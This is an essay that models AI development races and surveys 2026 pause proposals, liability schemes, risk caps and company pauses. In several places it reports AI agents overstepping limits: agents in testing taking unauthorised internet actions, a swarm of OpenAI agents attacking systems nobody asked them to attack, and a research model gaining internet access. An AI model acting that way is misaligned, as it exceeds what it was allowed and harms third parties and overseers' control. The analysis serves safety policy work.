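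If one company alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is 27 per cent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Rivals therefore respond to restraint, but much less than in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Gan also finds risk compensation, in which the companies race faster when safety research becomes more productive and so lose 26 to 34 per cent of the gain in safety.

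### Would publishing everything end the race?

Gan finds that complete openness would slow the companies to the pace of the common rule. If every company published its discoveries about capabilities immediately, all of them would work from the same technology and arrive at the same time, so there would be no prize for speed. Each company's research would also advance every other company's systems, so the company would bear its full share of the added danger along with its share of the benefit of arriving earlier. It would therefore weigh the two in the same proportions as the common rule does.

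The result holds only if companies publish all their research immediately. A company that publishes after six months has a six-month head start, and one that keeps some research private can use that research to race. Gan also notes that foreign rivals would read the findings, which the model leaves out. The model also assumes that catastrophe comes from the companies' own development, and it includes no outsiders who might misuse what they read. The result therefore does not support publishing model weights, and a company that did so could still keep its methods and its next model private.

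### How rivals have responded to a pause

Developers in these models can keep holding back if rivals notice a pause and respond to it, and if slowing down reduces the danger. In Tan's model, developers race because nobody responds to a pause. Even when rivals do respond, a large enough prize can make racing alone profitable. How real developers respond therefore matters, and in 2026 there were a few cases to examine.

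In August OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic had done the same by 2 September, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The second pause came within about two weeks of the first, as it would with the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But AI agents in testing environments had taken unauthorised actions on the internet, which gave both companies a reason to pause regardless of what their rivals did. Both pauses were also partial and temporary, so the companies gave up less than firms that stop permanently in *Racing to Ruin*.

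At the end of November, Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, which is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying its own model. A better test of the theory would be whether a rival with no safety problem of its own delays training and lets outsiders confirm the delay.

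## Rules and agreements that make waiting worthwhile

The companies that paused some of their training in 2026 did so by choice, but a law or an agreement can change what a developer gains by waiting. In the release example, a developer that would lose 6 by coming second waits only if it puts the chance of a rival release below one in three, so at one-half it publishes. It would wait if a rule cut the loss to 2, or if an agreement cut the chance of a rival release to one in four.

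Neither would help a developer that had nothing to gain by waiting, either because it bore too little of the harm or because its tests would expose too few harmful models. Liability would make the developer bear more of the harm, and better testing would expose more of the harmful models.

### Paying for harm in advance

In Tan's model of a race to deploy AGI, the expected loss from a disaster cancels out because a competitor that holds back suffers it too. Tan would break the symmetry with a penalty, C, that only the leader pays. As before, V is the prize, S the follower's share of it, π the chance of success, D the damage to each competitor and I the cost of deployment. The leader now expects

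L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)(D + C) − I,

and the follower's payoff doesn't change. The race threshold rises to

[I + (1 − π)C]/[(1 − 2S)π].

A planner who counted the damage to both competitors would deploy only if V exceeded [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π. If the winner takes everything, the race threshold equals the planner's when the penalty C is 2D. With a deployment cost of 10, a 0.8 chance of success and damage of 100 to each competitor, a penalty of 200 raises the race threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, the planner's threshold.

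The penalty has to be double the damage because a competitor that expects its rival to deploy ignores even its own loss, since waiting wouldn't prevent it. If it expected the rival to hold back, it would already count its own loss, and a penalty of 100 would be enough. A penalty of 200 would then block some deployments that benefit the two competitors overall.

After a disaster that killed everyone, nobody could collect the penalty. Tan would therefore make the developer hand over the money before deployment, either to an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond, which holds the capital in a legally separate company. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would lose the money even if nothing went wrong. This doesn't match Tan's formula, which charges the penalty only after a disaster. If the developer is certain to lose the money, the sum can be smaller,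 2(1 − π)D, which is 40 in the example instead of 200.

Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin and thinks the scheme would work best for disasters that people survive, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. A smaller deposit would still raise the threshold. Tan also argues that it would deter the worst disasters, because a developer can't tell in advance how bad the results of a misaligned system will be. That is plausible if the same safety work prevents both kinds of disaster. But a developer loses the deposit for lacking a certificate, so the deposit protects people only as well as the certifier's tests do. A competitor that expects to dominate the world may also think the deposit worth losing.

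Tort law, which lets people sue for harm caused by carelessness, already makes AI developers pay for some of the harm they cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that new AI legislation should not weaken this liability, and that complying with the legislation should not shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz and Amodei both think liability isn't enough alone. It works least well where the damage would exceed what the company owns, because the company can't pay for the excess.

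### Sharing the prize

The other remedy in Tan's model is to give the follower more. The race threshold reaches the planner's threshold when the follower's share is

S* = (1 − π)D/[I + 2(1 − π)D].

The table keeps the deployment cost at 10 and the chance of success at 0.8. As in Tan's formula, the leader pays the penalty only after a disaster.

| Damage to each competitor | Penalty needed if the winner takes all | Follower's share needed without a penalty | Penalty needed if the follower gets a quarter |
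|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 14% | None |
| 100 | 200 | 40% | 75 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 49% | 975 |

The two remedies work well together, since a modest share for the loser cuts the penalty by more than half. When the loser's share is one-half, no prize is large enough to start a race. Only the leader pays for deployment, so each competitor would prefer that the other deploy first.

Tan suggests setting the share above S* as a precaution, arguing that the benefits lost through delay are finite and recoverable. But some cannot be recovered, such as the benefits to people who die before a cure arrives.

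Collecting the money is difficult here too. Tan has in mind a "windfall clause", an idea from 2020 under which the winner redistributes part of its gains. But in Tan's race the winner dominates everybody else, so it could refuse to pay. The sharing would have to take a form that the winner couldn't undo, such as rivals exchanging stakes in each other's companies before anyone wins. Competition authorities might well object.

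Monitoring lets competitors take their time while nobody is close to deployment. Once someone is close, it can make them rush instead, because a laggard that sees its rival about to win may launch an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize, so the laggard loses less if its rival wins.

### A cap on danger and a limit on delay

A regulator could instead limit the danger directly. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the example of capping the existential risk each company may run at 1 per cent a month. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise to enforce such a cap and also promise that no stage of development will arrive more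 than a year late. The year represents the lead over a rival that the model doesn't include.

A company in the model divides its computing power among customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. The hazard rate is

[h + k × (speed of development)] × e⁻ᴷ,

where h is the danger of having a model of the present capability in use, k is the danger of moving to a stronger one, and K is the stock of safety knowledge. Raising K by 0.69 halves the hazard. Slower development spreads the dangerous steps over more months without removing any, and it prolongs exposure to the models that already exist. So delay usually helps only if safety knowledge grows in the meantime.

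The scenario comes from Gan's study of the race between three companies. At full speed, the race lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers must halve the danger 5.8 times. With all the company's computing power on safety, each halving takes just under three months, so the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus a year's delay.

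If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the task takes 34 months and no rule can keep both the cap on danger and the delay limit. The two can be compatible only if productivity is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the assumed value. Below that, a regulator could keep the cap by allowing a longer delay, or keep the delay limit by letting the danger rise. It can't guarantee both unless it has grounds for ruling out productivity that low.

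The same arithmetic gives the minimum for other leads, with the cap unchanged.

| Delay the lead allows | Time available | Productivity must be at least |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24 months | 0.72 |
| 12 months | 30 months | 0.57 |
| 24 months | 42 months | 0.41 |
| 60 months | 78 months | 0.22 |

An agreement that bound the rival would allow a longer delay, which would make the cap easier to keep even if safety research proved slow.

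At the minimum of 0.57, the company has no computing power left for development, so Gan also looks for a plan that would work. In the first year the company puts all its computing power into safety and develops nothing. It then does the development it would have done at full speed, a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so this takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can still support safety research. The company can keep both promises with this plan if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan doesn't know whether any plan would work.

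At a productivity of 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of services. They receive no services for the first 30 months, which seems hard to sustain for a company that depends on its revenue. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the assumed value, 7.5 months of safety work at the start would be enough. Customers would then lose 4.1 per cent of the value, and the risk would still be about 8 per cent.

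The monthly cap does little on its own to reduce the risk. Thirty months spent exactly at the cap would bring a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than in the full-speed race. The risk is much lower under Gan's plan because the hazard reaches the cap only at the end.

All these figures rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, whose staff supposed, for illustration, that a good safety regime could cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. Gan treats that regime as a year's pause and infers that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. Nobody has measured this. The productivity limits stay the same if the full-speed risk is 25 or 5 per cent, provided the regulator lowers the cap in proportion. Gan also assumes that the company obeys and that somebody can measure the hazard. The second assumption is a large one, given how little present tests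 reveal.

### When in the race to stop

Gan's model also shows which months of delay are worth most. If development resumes at the same speed after a pause, a month's pause is worthwhile while

(share of later danger that a month's research removes) × (danger still ahead) > (danger of standing still for a month).

At the start of the 18-month scenario, the left side is 0.119 and the right side is 0.002. The left side shrinks as the remaining danger falls, and the right side grows because pausing is riskier with more capable models. After about 16 months, a pause adds more danger than it removes.

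Bostrom advised hurrying to the dangerous system and pausing there. He and Gan disagree because Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive at every stage. If safety research became three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learned early on no longer applied to later models, the best time for a year's pause would be about nine months in. Either change alone would make almost no difference. A pause that late might also come after the company had broken the cap.

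A company can do more safety research without delaying its models by using computing power that would have served customers. Gan (2026) calculates in a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, that using this computing power early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. Customers lose about two months' worth of services, and every model arrives on its original date, so a rival gains nothing. Slowing capability research instead would sacrifice less if the company couldn't quickly switch research computers to serving customers once development ended.

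### What people proposed and did in 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By late September, the letter had more than 1,300 signatures, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

The AI Futures Project responded a week after the letter with four options for the United States alone:

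- a temporary pause, in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research that the company publishes;
- a lag, so that only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research;
- a cap on risk, with outside assessors estimating each company's risk.

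In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower AI progress in three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, developers in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He cited the growing use of AI to build AI and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

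OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

On 29 September, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December.

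At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period before a much more capable model could help to improve its successors. The wait would initially be perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. It will also delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company would extend this delay if necessary.

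| Measure | Whom it binds | How others could check | What the time would produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nobody | Nothing to check yet | Tools for verifying a later slowdown |
| AI Futures Project's options | All leading US developers, if the government adopts them | Auditors inside the companies | Published safety research or regular risk estimates, but little from the simple pause |
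| September essay | Anthropic, for the evaluators; the other steps need rivals or governments | The evaluators | Safety research on current models |
| OpenAI's pause | OpenAI | Only through what OpenAI discloses | Tighter containment |
| White House Accord | Companies that signed, voluntarily | Outside auditors | Audits, which can run without any delay |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | All leading US developers, if Congress adopts it | Evaluators and a government agency | Evidence about a model before it helps to build the next |
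| Wait of 14 days | Anthropic | The evaluators | The same, in less time |

Checking is hardest where an auditor has to judge the purpose of a piece of work. Much safety research also makes models more capable, so a company could pass off capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish their safety work. A company that labelled capability research as safety work would then pay for all of it and share the results with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments, so the group suggests starting with a minimum of about 5 per cent and raising it once the rule works. For the lag, auditors would have to decide whether a given use of a model counts as AI research.

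Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend preparation without the slowdown, with governments avoiding heavy regulation for now while they build the capacity to regulate well later. This applies the reasoning behind quasi-option value to the government itself, since new information has no value to a regulator that can't act on it. Most of what the employees asked for is this kind of preparation, and little would be lost by doing it even if AI proves safe. However, this approach doesn't settle what to do if the danger comes before the capacity is ready.

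### How much time the proposals would buy

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, ran the November proposals through the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. If, from January 2027, every improvement had to wait 60 to 90 days, AI able to do all AI research would arrive about two months later than otherwise, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would arrive 3.5 to 5 months later. The 14-day wait would delay these two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, and the six-week training delay would delay them by two or three days. The estimates are uncertain, but the delays are small because a company under any of these rules continues its research with its older models.

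Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days wholly inadequate. He had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 km/h.

He is right if the aim is to gain years, but two weeks could still be worth having as a period for testing. At the release example's rate of 1 a month, they cost about 0.5, so a 5 per cent chance of exposing a harmful model would justify them. The true cost is probably lower because the company can sell the model in the meantime. Customers may then find faults before the model helps to build its successor, an advantage the AI Futures Project also sees in its longer lag. The value of the wait depends heavily on whether a bad finding would extend it. Under the proposed law, an agency could lengthen the wait and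 the government could block a dangerous model, whereas Anthropic alone controls its 14-day wait.

Lifland's measure also undervalues the six-week delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay's main purpose is to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Nobody can recall stolen weights, so better security could be worth far more than two or three days.

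Of the AI Futures Project's options, Gan finds minimum shares of computing power more dependable than the lag. Across ten versions of how safety research might work, the minimum shares cut the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, while the lag's effect ranged from a 36-point cut to a 12-point increase. The lag slows development most near the end, when the existing models are already dangerous, so it helps mainly if research on those models is especially productive, as the AI Futures Project believes it is. If safety research achieved nothing, even the minimum shares would raise the risk by about 5 points.

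In August, the group thought a cap on risk would be the ideal system if assessors could run it well. It now thinks a risk cap is the wrong way to slow AI for the time being, and Lifland favours limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

### Incumbents and rivals abroad

Some critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect them. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings that government intervention could mainly preserve the profits of established firms. When Anthropic called for a pause earlier in 2026, Scientific American noted that the company had confidentially filed to go public only days before, and that sceptics saw the call as business strategy.

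Theory gives this suspicion some support. Rivals in the ordinary preemption game would welcome a rule against racing even if the technology were harmless, so a company's support for slowing down is weak evidence of danger. It is better to look at what the company does with the time and whom the rule burdens. Fixed-cost audits and licences burden small firms most. A waiting period that applies only to frontier models burdens the leaders and gives others a chance to catch up, which is hard to explain as protection for incumbents.

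The AI Futures Project warns that a government with discretion could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes. Shares of computing power are harder to abuse because auditors can count them.

None of the American proposals would bind developers in China. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but expects China to need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, since Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and methods. The United States could also speed up again if it was about to lose its lead. Amodei puts the lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, which he thinks is enough for reasonable precautions. He would also restrict chip exports. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to seek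 an agreement with China.

They disagree largely about how fast safety research can go, which Gan's regulator doesn't know. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a regulator that enforces the cap by slowing development uses up a 12-month lead. At half that productivity it would need a lead of 25 months, and at a quarter, 52 months.

Only an agreement that includes China could provide that much time. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is far short of a limit on development. A long agreement would also create a new danger. Both countries would accumulate computing power that they weren't using for AI research, so development could be extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. The AI Futures Project has proposed that each side be able to destroy the other's computing power, so that neither would gain by breaking the agreement.
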